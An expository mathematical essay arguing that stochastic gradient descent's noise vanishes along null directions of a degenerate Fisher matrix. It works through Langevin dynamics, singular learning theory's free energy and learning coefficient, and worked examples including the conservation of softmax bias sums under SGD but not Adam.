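# Why SGD does not diffuse along the null directions of a degenerate Fisher matrix

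## Stochastic gradient descent, Langevin dynamics and the Bayesian posterior

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual algorithm for fitting neural networks, and many smaller statistical models, to data. It repeatedly moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the error on a small random sample of the training examples. Each step uses a new sample, so the path is random, and with a constant step size the parameters never quite settle. Much of the theory of SGD treats it as a rough version of Langevin dynamics, a random process from physics. At the right temperature, that process converges to the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over parameters that Bayes's rule gives given the data.

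Large models usually have curves and surfaces of parameters that fit the data equally well. For Bayesian learning, a well-developed theory predicts which of these parameters receive most of the probability. If SGD sampled from the posterior, this theory would also apply to trained networks. One obstacle is that the random part of an SGD step has no component along directions in which the model's predictions stay the same, and those are the directions that lead from one equally good solution to the next.

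### The SGD step and its noise

Let w be the vector of a model's d parameters, and let p(z | w) be the probability that the model assigns to an example z. (In supervised learning z is a pair of input and output, and p is the probability of the output given the input.) The training loss over n examples is the average negative log-likelihood:

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | w)

Write gᵢ(w) for the gradient of the i-th example's own loss, −log p(zᵢ | w). Ordinary gradient descent averages all n of these gradients at every step. SGD averages only the B gradients in a random minibatch. If ĝ(w) stands for that smaller average and η for the learning rate, the update is

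wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ĝ(wₜ)

The minibatch gradient is right on average, so it splits into the full gradient and an error ξ with mean zero:

ĝ(w) = ∇L(w) + ξ, with Cov(ξ) = C(w)/B

C(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(w) gᵢ(w)ᵀ − ∇L(w) ∇L(w)ᵀ

The matrix C(w) is the covariance of the per-example gradients. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) point out in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* that it depends on the model, the data and the current parameters, but not on η or B. The formula for the covariance of ξ is exact when the minibatch is sampled with replacement. Sampling without replacement multiplies the covariance by about 1 − B/n, which is zero when the batch is the whole data set.

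The variance, across examples, of the slope of the loss along a unit vector v is vᵀC(w)v. SGD jitters along v because these slopes differ between examples, so if every example has the same slope, SGD does not jitter along v, however small the batch.

### Langevin dynamics and its stationary law

Langevin dynamics began as a model of a particle in a fluid. A force pulls the particle downhill while molecular collisions kick it about, equally hard from every side. With the loss in the role of the energy, the equation is

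dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2T) dWₜ

where Wₜ is Brownian motion, independent in every coordinate, and T is the temperature. On a computer one takes an ordinary gradient step of size η and adds Gaussian noise of variance 2ηT to each parameter.

After a long run, the parameters have a density proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). If ρ(w) is the density, the gradient carries probability downhill, a flow of −ρ∇L, and the random kicks carry it from dense regions to sparse ones, a flow of −T∇ρ. If ρ ∝ exp(−L/T), then ∇ρ = −ρ∇L/T, so the second flow equals +ρ∇L and cancels the first at every point, leaving the density unchanged. This cancellation requires kicks of the same strength in every direction and at every point. It also requires exp(−L/T) to have a finite integral, which can fail when equally good parameters extend to infinity. A bounded parameter space or a penalty on large weights prevents this.

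The posterior has the same form. Bayes's rule multiplies a prior density φ(w) by the probability of each example, which gives a posterior proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)). If the prior is flat, this is exp(−L/T) with T = 1/n. A prior that is not flat adds −log φ(w)/n to the loss. So Langevin dynamics at temperature 1/n samples from the posterior, given enough time, and statisticians use it for this purpose. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the practical version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to each step of minibatch gradient descent.

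The gradient is zero throughout a valley, a connected set of parameters that all attain the minimum loss, so nothing pulls the process back to where it started. The random noise still acts in every direction, including along the valley, so the process wanders along it.

### Fisher matrices and singular models

The Fisher matrix measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small change in its parameters. It is the expected outer product

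F(w) = E[∇log p(z | w) ∇log p(z | w)ᵀ]

where the expectation runs over outputs that the model itself generates at w. Some authors average over the true data distribution instead, among them Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, and the paper *Dead Directions* (2026). The two versions agree wherever the model matches the truth exactly. A null direction is a vector v with F(w)v = 0, and along it the predictions do not change to first order.

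The smallest useful example has two parameters, x and y. The model predicts a real number z with mean f = xy and Gaussian noise of variance 1. The log-likelihood is −(z − xy)²/2 plus a constant, and its gradient is (z − xy) times the vector (y, x). Since z − xy has variance 1 under the model, the Fisher matrix is the outer product of (y, x) with itself:

F(x, y) = [ y², xy ; xy, x² ]

This matrix times the vector (x, −y) is zero for all x and y. The predictions depend only on the product xy, and a small step along (x, −y) leaves that product unchanged to first order, because it raises one factor in the same proportion as it lowers the other. If the best-fitting product is 1, the minimum-loss parameters form two valleys, the branches of the hyperbola xy = 1, and (x, −y) is tangent to the valley at every point. At the origin the whole matrix is zero, so every direction is null.

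Murfet and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite. A model that fails either condition is strictly singular. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) applies these terms at individual points, so a model is singular at w if F(w) is not positive definite. The model f = xy fails both conditions and is also singular in this pointwise sense. The same is true of most neural networks, for much the same reason. In a network of rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged. For feedforward networks of this kind, Murfet and colleagues find that the Fisher matrix is degenerate at all nontrivial weight vectors.

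### SGD as an approximate sampler

The best-known case for reading SGD as Bayesian inference comes from Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They kept the learning rate constant, let SGD bounce around a minimum w\*, and asked how the resulting cloud of parameters compares with the posterior. To get an answer in closed form they made four assumptions:

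- The gradient noise is Gaussian, on the ground that a minibatch gradient is an average of many independent terms.
- Its covariance C is constant over the region that SGD visits.
- The steps are small enough for a differential equation to replace them.
- The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl, L(w) = ½(w − w\*)ᵀH(w − w\*) up to a constant, whose Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite.

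Under these assumptions SGD becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a random walk on a spring. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum, with a covariance S that solves

SH + HS = (η/B) C

The posterior for the same bowl is also a Gaussian, with covariance H⁻¹/n, so Mandt and colleagues could tune SGD to approximate it. They found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the SGD distribution to the posterior is smallest at the constant learning rate η = (2B/n) · d/tr(C), where tr(C)/d is the average noise variance per parameter. If the matrix (2B/n)C⁻¹ replaces the single learning rate, SGD samples the posterior exactly. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the measured covariance of the iterates was close to the one the equation predicts.

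The same calculation yields an effective temperature. Suppose the noise is equally strong in all directions, with C the identity matrix. Then S = (η/2B)H⁻¹, which is the covariance of exp(−L/T) at

T = η/(2B)

A larger learning rate raises the temperature and a larger batch lowers it. The temperature matches that of the posterior when η/(2B) = 1/n. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, that means a learning rate of 0.004. Chaudhari and Soatto also use η/(2B) to measure noise strength, but they prove that, under their assumptions, the stationary density of SGD takes the form exp(−L/T), where L is the loss being minimised, only if the noise is isotropic. If the noise is anisotropic, a single temperature may not describe the spread in every direction.

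The online tutorial *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* sets the gradient-noise covariance C equal to the Hessian H, a good approximation when the model is correct, and obtains a distribution of SGD iterates with the same width in all directions. It then identifies this distribution with exp(−L/T), which would follow only if the loss had the same curvature in all directions. In an experiment, the tutorial runs SGD on a mixture of two normal distributions, with 200 data points and parameters close to a singular set. The iterates are centred at a mixing weight of 0.31, while the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.49, so a Gaussian centred on the minimum cannot be right. The tutorial also reports predicted variances about ten times too large, but this is because its formula leaves out the learning rate, which was 0.1 in that run.

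The small-step assumption also has limits. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) start from the discrete update and find a term proportional to the squared gradient. The Langevin approximation drops this term, although it is of the same order as the noise that the approximation keeps. In a one-dimensional example whose curvature varies from batch to batch, the approximation predicts a finite spread over a range of learning rates where the variance of real SGD grows exponentially.

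For singular models, the more serious problem is rank. Mandt and colleagues note that if C lacks full rank, the stationary covariance does too. They then assume that C has full rank, and say that one could ensure this by adding a little isotropic Gaussian noise. But C is the covariance of n gradient vectors, one per training example, so its rank is at most n − 1, and a network with more parameters than training examples must have directions without noise. Chaudhari and Soatto measured a rank between 0.3% and 2% of the number of parameters in three small image classifiers.

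The assumption of a bowl-shaped loss fails in the same places. Along a valley the loss is constant, so H has a zero eigenvalue there and is not positive definite. For a direction v with both Hv = 0 and Cv = 0, the equation for S reduces to 0 = 0 along v, so it does not determine S there. In the linearised process, the parameters keep their initial spread along v. Adding isotropic noise would change this, but only by introducing Langevin dynamics in the directions where SGD lacks it.

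Despite this, researchers still compare SGD with Langevin dynamics. Ignashin and colleagues describe the Langevin view as a dominant line of work on SGD. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) studies networks that begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data. It calls SGD "formally a Gibbs sampler", that is, a sampler for a density of the form exp(−L/T). The paper's convergence statement assumes non-degenerate noise.

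### The argument from null directions

Singular learning theory, developed chiefly by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes the posterior in models like f = xy. All the parameters in a valley have the same likelihood, so under a flat prior the probability of a region depends on the volume of nearly optimal parameters around it. The learning coefficient describes how that volume scales. As the data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the most degenerate solutions. Levine calls it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason in advance to expect SGD to do so, but cites growing empirical evidence that it does.

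The argument that follows gives a specific reason for doubt. A similar argument appears in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The post shows for simple models that gradient noise near a critical point is proportional to the Hessian, and infers that SGD cannot move along degenerate directions. The argument here uses the Fisher matrix instead and covers only the effect of the noise. Its third premise has wide but qualified support. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe C(w) as approximately proportional to the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the observed outputs in place of the model's own. They also warn that the empirical matrix often approximates the true one poorly.

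1. Among regions of parameter space that fit the data equally well, the posterior gives more probability to those with more volume.
2. Noise can give a training algorithm the same preference only by spreading the parameters along those regions.
3. SGD's noise is shaped like the Fisher matrix.
4. Noise of that shape is zero along the null directions of the Fisher matrix, which are the directions in which the equally good solutions extend.

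Hence SGD's noise does not produce the posterior's preference for volume.

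## What the free energy and the learning coefficient count as entropy

The argument's first premise is that, among regions that fit equally well, the posterior favours those with more volume. To make this precise, let K(w) be the excess loss at w, the amount by which L(w) exceeds its minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, where each piece of volume counts in proportion to the prior density φ. The Bayesian score of a region is its marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and the free energy is minus the logarithm of that number:

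F = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw

If two regions A and B have free energies F_A and F_B, the posterior odds of A against B are exp(F_B − F_A). The exponential depends on w only through the loss, so one can do the integral one loss level at a time:

∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw = exp(−nL_min) · n ∫₀^∞ exp(−nε) V(ε) dε

A region with more volume at every loss level therefore has more posterior probability, for any number of examples. The integrand is the exponential of −(nε − log V(ε)). In physics, free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and entropy is the logarithm of the number of available states. Here nε is the energy and log V(ε) is the entropy. A higher loss level has more energy but also contains more parameter values, and the posterior concentrates near the level that minimizes nε − log V(ε).

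*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives the same balance from Bayes's rule. The free energy equals the posterior average of nL plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the posterior were the prior restricted to the set K ≤ ε, that divergence would equal −log V(ε). Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret −log₂ V(ε) as the number of bits needed to specify a parameter with error at most ε.

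### The volume law and the free energy expansion

For a real-analytic loss (one that equals its power series near every point) and a smooth, positive prior on a bounded region, the volume near the minimum follows a simple law:

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the integer m is the multiplicity. In a regular model with d parameters, the set K ≤ ε is a small ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. When λ is smaller, the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. In Furman and Lau's terms, halving an already small error takes about λ more bits.

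When m = 1 and V(ε) = cε^λ, the balance nε − λ log ε is lowest at ε = λ/n, so the posterior concentrates at an excess loss of order 1/n. The integral over loss levels is then cΓ(λ+1)n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, and its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. If m is larger, the extra logarithms in V(ε) multiply the integral by about (log n)^(m−1).

This calculation treats the loss as a fixed function, whereas a training loss varies with the sample. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, takes λ and m from the expected loss and shows that sampling noise in the excess training loss has size about √(K/n). At the excess losses that matter, K is of order 1/n, so n times the noise is of order one. Sampling therefore changes the constant term but not the terms that grow with n. If w₀ is a parameter with minimum expected loss, the result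 is

F = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* prints a remainder that goes to zero, which is too strong. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) is explicit that approximations which stop at the log n term differ from the free energy by an amount of constant order. For regular models the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, the standard penalty of ½ log n per parameter. As Watanabe (2012) explains in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, λ takes the place of half the parameter count in singular models.

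Besides analyticity, the expansion requires that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio be at most a fixed multiple of K near the optimum. This holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but it can fail for a singular model that cannot. The preference for singular regions also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2 in singular models.

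### A smooth valley

Suppose the loss is

L(x, y) = a(x) y²/2

with a(x) positive and x confined to an interval. The line y = 0 is a valley, and a(x) is the curvature across it at position x. At that position, the points with loss at most ε form a strip of width 2√(2ε/a(x)). Adding up the strips gives

V(ε) = 2√(2ε) ∫ a(x)^(−1/2) dx

for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. There are two parameters, but only the one that crosses the valley contributes to the exponent.

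We get the posterior density along the valley by integrating exp(−L/T) over y at fixed x. The integral is Gaussian and equals √(2πT/a(x)), so the density of x is proportional to a(x)^(−1/2). A stretch with a quarter of the curvature has twice the density, entirely because the strip is wider there.

In higher dimensions the weight is one over the square root of the determinant of the Hessian across the valley. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that exp(−L/T) converges to a density of this kind as T goes to zero, on any smooth set of minima where the loss has positive curvature in every direction across the set. The limiting density is positive everywhere on the valley, so the posterior does not concentrate at the widest point even at zero temperature.

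For the model f = xy with best-fitting product 1, the curvature across the hyperbola is x² + y², so the posterior density per unit length along it is proportional to 1/√(x² + y²). This density is about seven times higher at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1), although the model makes the same predictions at both points.

### Two crossing valleys

If the best-fitting product is 0 instead of 1, the excess loss of the same model is x²y²/2. Drop the factor ½ and take

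L(x, y) = x²y² on the square [−1, 1]²

The minimum-loss set is now the two axes, which cross at the origin. The condition L ≤ ε means |xy| ≤ √ε. In the quarter where x and y are positive, y can run up to 1 while x is below √ε, and up to √ε/x after that. The area of the quarter is

√ε + ∫_{√ε}^1 (√ε/x) dx = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

and the four quarters together give

V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

The exponent is still 1/2, but the logarithm means that m = 2. With a million examples, the extra factor of log n is about 14, ignoring constants.

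The logarithm comes from the region near the crossing. At distance x from the origin, the curvature across the x-axis is 2x², so the weight a(x)^(−1/2) is proportional to 1/|x|, and its integral diverges at zero. As ε shrinks, the near-optimal volume concentrates near the crossing, but only slowly. The square where |x| and |y| are both at most 0.1 covers 1% of the parameter space and contains 42% of the near-optimal volume at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 69% at ε = 10⁻¹².

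### A valley with a flatter floor

Raising one exponent changes λ itself. Let

L(x, y) = x⁴y² on the same square

The minimum-loss set is again the two axes, but the loss now rises only as the fourth power of the distance from the y-axis. The condition L ≤ ε means x²|y| ≤ √ε. In the positive quarter, y can reach 1 while x is below ε^(1/4), and √ε/x² after that, so the area is

ε^(1/4) + ∫_{ε^(1/4)}^1 (√ε/x²) dx = 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2)

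and therefore

V(ε) = 4(2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2))

As ε shrinks, the term in ε^(1/4) dominates, which gives λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Two rules listed by Watanabe confirm the exponents. When two losses depend on separate parameters, the learning coefficient of their product is the smaller of their two coefficients, and the learning coefficient of their sum is the sum of the two. Since x⁴ has λ = 1/4, while x² and y² each have λ = 1/2, x⁴y² has λ = 1/4, x²y² has λ = 1/2, and the ordinary bowl x² + y² has λ = 1.

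The local learning coefficient depends only on the volume in a small ball around one point. For x⁴y², it is 1/2 on the x-axis away from the origin, where the loss is quadratic across the valley, and 1/4 everywhere on the y-axis. Larsson proves that for any real-analytic loss, the low-temperature density converges on each set of points with the same λ and m, once it is rescaled for that set. For x⁴y², the limiting weight is proportional to 1/x² along the x-axis and to 1/√|y| along the y-axis.

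### From exponents to posterior odds

If two regions have the same minimum loss and m = 1, but λ is 1/4 in one and 1/2 in the other, their free energies differ by ¼ log n, ignoring constant terms. The posterior odds in favour of the more degenerate region are therefore n^(1/4), or about 32 at n = 10⁶. Doubling these odds takes sixteen times as much data.

For L = x⁴y², we can also calculate the constants. The integral of exp(−nL) is approximately 1.06 n^(−1/4) over the neighbourhood of the y-axis between y = ½ and y = 1, and approximately 1.77 n^(−1/2) over the neighbourhood of the x-axis between x = ½ and x = 1. With these constants, the odds at a million examples are 19 to 1 instead of 32 to 1.

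A small difference in fit can cancel an advantage of this size. The term nL in the free energy is proportional to n, so a gap in loss of ¼ log n/n, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ at a million examples, cancels the whole factor of 32. The premise therefore covers only regions that fit equally well.

### Length, width and the learning coefficient

People often speak of the volume of a valley as if it were one thing, but it enters the free energy in two places. For the smooth valley L = a(x)y²/2 under a flat prior, the free energy is

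F = nL_min + ½ log n − log ∫ a(x)^(−1/2) dx + a fixed constant

The integral grows with the length and width of the valley. Doubling the length lowers the free energy by log 2, or 0.69, and so does dividing the curvature by four. Neither reduction depends on n. The learning coefficient multiplies log n in the free energy, and changing the length or the positive curvature of a smooth valley does not alter it.

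Murfet and colleagues make the same separation for a valley with d′ directions across it and curvatures c₁, …, c_d′. Near a point in the valley, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d′/2)/√(c₁⋯c_d′), so the curvatures appear only in the prefactor. They use this formula to criticise Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's older measure of flatness, which compares the near-optimal volume with ε^(d/2). If d′ is less than d, this is the wrong power of ε, so the resulting "entropy" depends on the arbitrary choice of tolerance.

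At realistic n, the constant can outweigh the exponent. A valley with λ = 1/2 could make up a factor of 32 by being 32 times as long or by having a thousandth of the curvature. At 10¹⁰ examples, it would have to make up a factor of 316.

The local learning coefficient is the same at every point of a smooth valley. If SGD stayed where it landed in such a valley, it would therefore lose the posterior's preference for wide stretches and long valleys, which comes from the constant term. It would lose the preference for small λ only if it also failed to move from less degenerate regions to more degenerate ones. In the example x⁴y², it could make that move by travelling along the x-axis to the origin and then out along the y-axis.

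### Vaintrob's objection at finite n

In the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory), Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the expansion is correct for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, but objects that large networks may never come near that limit. This objection casts doubt on replacing V(ε) with its limiting power law, but not on the first premise, because the volume formula at the start of this section holds at every n.

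One reason for doubt is that the remainder in the expansion, though bounded as n grows, can be large when there are many parameters. Vaintrob warns that the error may be exponential in their number. For a hundred independent copies of the example x⁴y², we can compare the region where every copy is on its y-axis stretch with the region where every copy is on its x-axis stretch. At n = 10⁶, the λ log n terms give log odds of 345, but the constants reduce the true figure to 294. That error is tolerable in the log odds, but it makes the odds wrong by a factor of about 10²².

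Vaintrob's other reason is that the theorem assumes exact singularities. Almost any small change to a loss function makes its Hessian positive definite at the minimum, except along directions where a symmetry in the architecture keeps the loss constant. The limiting λ is then the ordinary one for the remaining parameters, however degenerate the loss looks at a coarser scale.

The usual reply is to stop short of the limit. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a learning coefficient at each loss scale:

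λ(ε) = ε (d/dε) log V(ε)

Their example is the one-parameter loss c²w² + w⁴ with c small. The quartic term dominates at large ε, where λ(ε) is close to 1/4, and the quadratic term at small ε, where λ(ε) is close to 1/2. They place the change at ε ≈ c^(1/4), but this appears to be a slip. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴, so the change should come at ε ≈ c⁴. With c = 0.01, that is a loss of about 10⁻⁸. A posterior on a million examples sits at a loss of a few times 10⁻⁷, so it behaves much as if the singularity were exact. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) extends the idea to training time, describing a network stopped early as effectively singular because it has not yet resolved its weakest directions.

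For the examples above, the same definition at ε = 10⁻⁶ gives λ(ε) = 0.246 for x⁴y², very near its limit of 0.25. For x²y² it gives 0.44, which is further from the limit of 0.5 because the logarithm's effect shrinks slowly as ε decreases.

A singularity can affect Bayesian learning even when the true distribution is not exactly on it. Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, placed the true distribution off the singular set, at a Kullback–Leibler distance proportional to 1/n. When the parameter from the inputs to the hidden units had more than three dimensions, the Bayesian generalisation error was lower than that of the corresponding regular model for every such distribution. With three or fewer dimensions, it was higher for some distributions.

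These replies work best when small and large effects are well separated, as they are in c²w² + w⁴. Vaintrob gives two cases where they are not. One is fitting a matrix with a product of two smaller ones. The singular learning formula applies if the target's small singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest non-zero one. In the weight matrices of trained networks, however, Vaintrob reports that most singular values fall off gradually, with the i-th value roughly proportional to i^(−α) for α between 0.3 and 0.5. This leaves no natural cutoff between small and large values, and Vaintrob says that setting the tail to zero gets even the power law for the free energy wrong. The essay does not include the calculation.

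The other case is a network that learns modular addition. A mean-field analysis, which treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution, predicts the network's free energy, and Vaintrob says that experiments confirm the prediction. The leading term is a numerical integral over that distribution. No singularity determines this term, and it is not a rational number, although λ must be one.

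A defender can fairly answer that every asymptotic formula is open to this kind of doubt, and that measurements have to show where a formula works. In the largest test so far, Furman and Lau estimated λ by sampling in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them, and for which the exact value of λ is known. The estimates matched it in networks of up to 100 million parameters. But the data came from networks of the same form, so the singularities were exact, which made the test easier, and it does not cover the gradual spectra that Vaintrob has in mind.

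## Why null directions of the Fisher matrix receive no gradient noise

The fourth premise of the argument is that SGD's noise vanishes along the null directions of the Fisher matrix. We can prove this directly by treating each training example separately, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the third premise, that the noise has the same shape as the Fisher matrix, which is only approximately true.

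### The proof

Let s(z) = ∇log p(z | w) be the gradient of the log-likelihood for an example z, which statisticians call the score. The gradient of the loss on that example is −s(z). For any vector v,

vᵀF(w)v = E[(v·s(z))²]

where the average runs over examples that the model generates. If v is a null direction, the left side is zero. A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the square is zero with probability one. Hence v·s(z) = 0 for almost every example that the model could generate.

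Suppose that this also holds for the training examples. Then every per-example gradient is orthogonal to v, and so is any average of them. The minibatch gradient, the full gradient and the noise therefore all have zero component along v:

v·ĝ(w) = 0, v·∇L(w) = 0, v·ξ = 0

SGD averages per-example gradients whose components along a null direction v are all zero, so every minibatch gradient also has zero component along v, whatever the batch size. Multiplying by the learning rate still gives zero, so the step does not change v·w.

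In the model f = xy, the dot product of the score with the null direction (x, −y) is (z − xy)(xy − xy), which is zero for every z. A value of z far from the prediction xy produces a large gradient, but the gradient is still perpendicular to the null direction.

Plummer (2026), in *Observable Geometry of Singular Statistical Models*, describes the same condition in terms of distributions. The score has no component along v exactly when a small step of size t along v changes the model's distribution by an amount that shrinks faster than t. The average of any bounded function of the data then has zero derivative along v. A gradient is a first derivative, so changes that appear only at higher order do not contribute to it.

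### From the model's examples to the training data

The proof covers examples that the model might generate, but SGD uses real ones. For the result to carry over, any set of examples with probability zero under the model must also have probability zero under the data distribution. The exceptional examples with v·s(z) ≠ 0 then never turn up in training. Furman and Lau list a stronger condition among the standard assumptions of singular learning theory, namely that the model and the true distribution have the same support at every parameter. If the outputs are discrete, a finite training loss is enough, because an example with probability zero has infinite loss. The condition is unnecessary if the Fisher matrix is defined by averaging over the true distribution.

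The condition rules out noise along exactly null directions, but nearly null ones can still receive a lot of it. If the data distribution never exceeds M times the model's, the average of (v·s)² over the data is at most M times vᵀFv, and M can be large. For example, a classifier with a single bias that gives "yes" a probability of 10⁻⁶ has a Fisher information of about 10⁻⁶. If 1% of the training examples are "yes", the variance of the gradient is about 0.01, ten thousand times the Fisher information.

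For a neural network, let f(x, w) be the vector of outputs for an input x, and let J(x) be its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient on one example is J(x)ᵀr, where r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Its component along a parameter direction v is therefore r·(J(x)v). If J(x)v = 0 on every training input, this component is zero for every training example, whatever the targets are.

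If the outputs are the means of Gaussians with variance 1, the Fisher matrix is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over inputs. When this average is taken over the training inputs, the null directions are exactly the vectors v with J(x)v = 0 for every training input. The number of training examples limits the rank of this matrix, as it does the rank of C. With one output, 50,000 inputs and a million parameters, the null space has at least 950,000 dimensions. Moving the parameters along many of these directions can still change the predictions on new inputs.

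Whether a direction is null depends on the inputs used to compute the Fisher matrix. For the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the direction (0, 1) is null if we compute the matrix on inputs with x₂ = 0. But if the training set contains an example with x₂ = 3, that example's gradient has a component along (0, 1) unless the model already fits it perfectly.

### The null space can turn

The proof applies at a single parameter vector w, and the Fisher matrix may have different null directions at another. For f = xy, the null direction is (1, −1) at the point (1, 1) and (2, −½) at (2, ½), which is further along the same valley. These two directions are about 31 degrees apart.

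*Squared families* (2025) describes an extreme case, a class of probability models in which the score is always orthogonal to the parameter vector. The parameter vector is therefore a null direction, and this direction turns whenever the vector does. Batch normalisation has a similar effect. It rescales the input to each unit of a network to a standard variance, so multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive constant does not change the output, and the vector of those weights is a null direction.

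*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) gives a general rule for such symmetries. If a smooth transformation of the parameters never changes the loss, every minibatch gradient is orthogonal to the direction in which the transformation moves the parameters. The noise covariance multiplied by that direction is therefore zero.

Each SGD step is orthogonal to the null directions at its starting point, but a sequence of steps can still move the parameters along a curved valley. The proof rules out movement along v over many steps only if v stays null at every point where SGD computes a gradient.

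### A direction that stays null throughout training

This happens in the last layer of almost every classifier. The network computes a number aᵢ for each class i, adds a bias bᵢ, and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + bⱼ)

Adding a constant c to every bias multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by eᶜ, so the probabilities stay the same. The direction that raises all the biases equally is therefore null at every w.

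If the correct class is k, the loss is −log p_k. Its derivative with respect to the bias bᵢ is pᵢ for each wrong class and p_k − 1 for the correct one. The probabilities sum to 1, so these derivatives sum to zero on every example. Plain SGD therefore keeps the sum of the biases at its initial value, even as individual biases fluctuate, whatever the data and the learning-rate schedule.

Langevin dynamics changes the sum of the biases because it adds independent noise to each bias at every step. With η = 0.1 and T = 0.005, this noise has variance 2ηT = 0.001. If there are ten classes, the variance of the sum grows by 0.01 per step, so after 10,000 steps the sum has a standard deviation of 10.

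*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) tested the conservation law on a softmax regression with 512 classes. After 300 steps of SGD, the mean bias had changed by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is rounding error. Under Adam, it changed by 0.14. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. The components of the gradient sum to zero, but after this rescaling they generally do not, so Adam can move along a null direction even though the gradient has no component there. Momentum does not have this effect because it adds up past gradients, and the components of each one sum to zero.

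The same cancellation applies to the output embeddings of a language model, the vectors that convert its final hidden state into a score for each token. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that under SGD, gradients from the output layer leave the mean of these vectors unchanged. In a 125-million-parameter model trained with Adam on 20 billion tokens, the length of the mean embedding was 82% of the average embedding length. Changing Adam to use the same scaling for every token reduced this to 3%. The mean is not exactly zero, probably because the model also uses these vectors to represent its inputs.

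Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters by a fixed fraction at each step, also changes the sum of the biases, but deterministically. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay constant of 10⁻⁴, the sum loses about 10% of its value in 10,000 steps, on a path that depends only on its starting value. Kunin and colleagues tracked the corresponding sums of final-layer weights in VGG-16, an image classifier, for 100 passes through the training data. The sums followed the predicted exponential curves almost perfectly, although the individual weights moved erratically.

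### A null direction along which the function changes

The softmax direction changes nothing at any distance. In general, a null direction guarantees this only to first order. Consider a model with one parameter θ that predicts a target y from an input z of variance 1:

f = θ³z

The derivative of f with respect to θ is 3θ²z, which is zero at θ = 0. The Fisher matrix here is the single number 9θ⁴, so the θ direction is null at θ = 0. But the function still changes along this direction, from 0 at θ = 0 to z/8 at θ = 0.5.

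Suppose the true value is θ = 0 and the targets are standard Gaussian noise. The excess loss is then θ⁶/2. *Dead Directions* proves that if the divergence from the truth vanishes as t^(2k) along a path, the Fisher matrix in that direction vanishes as t^(2(k−1)). Here k = 3, so the Fisher information vanishes as θ⁴. The excess loss is zero only at θ = 0, so there is no valley, even though the direction is null and the learning coefficient is only 1/6.

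The noise returns as soon as θ leaves zero. The variance of the per-example gradient is about 0.0009 at θ = 0.1 and about 0.6 at θ = 0.5. But if θ starts at exactly zero, SGD never moves it, because every per-example gradient there is zero. This holds even if zero is a bad fit, as it would be if the true relationship were y = z plus noise, where the best value is θ = 1. Langevin dynamics would soon move away from zero, because its noise does not depend on the gradient.

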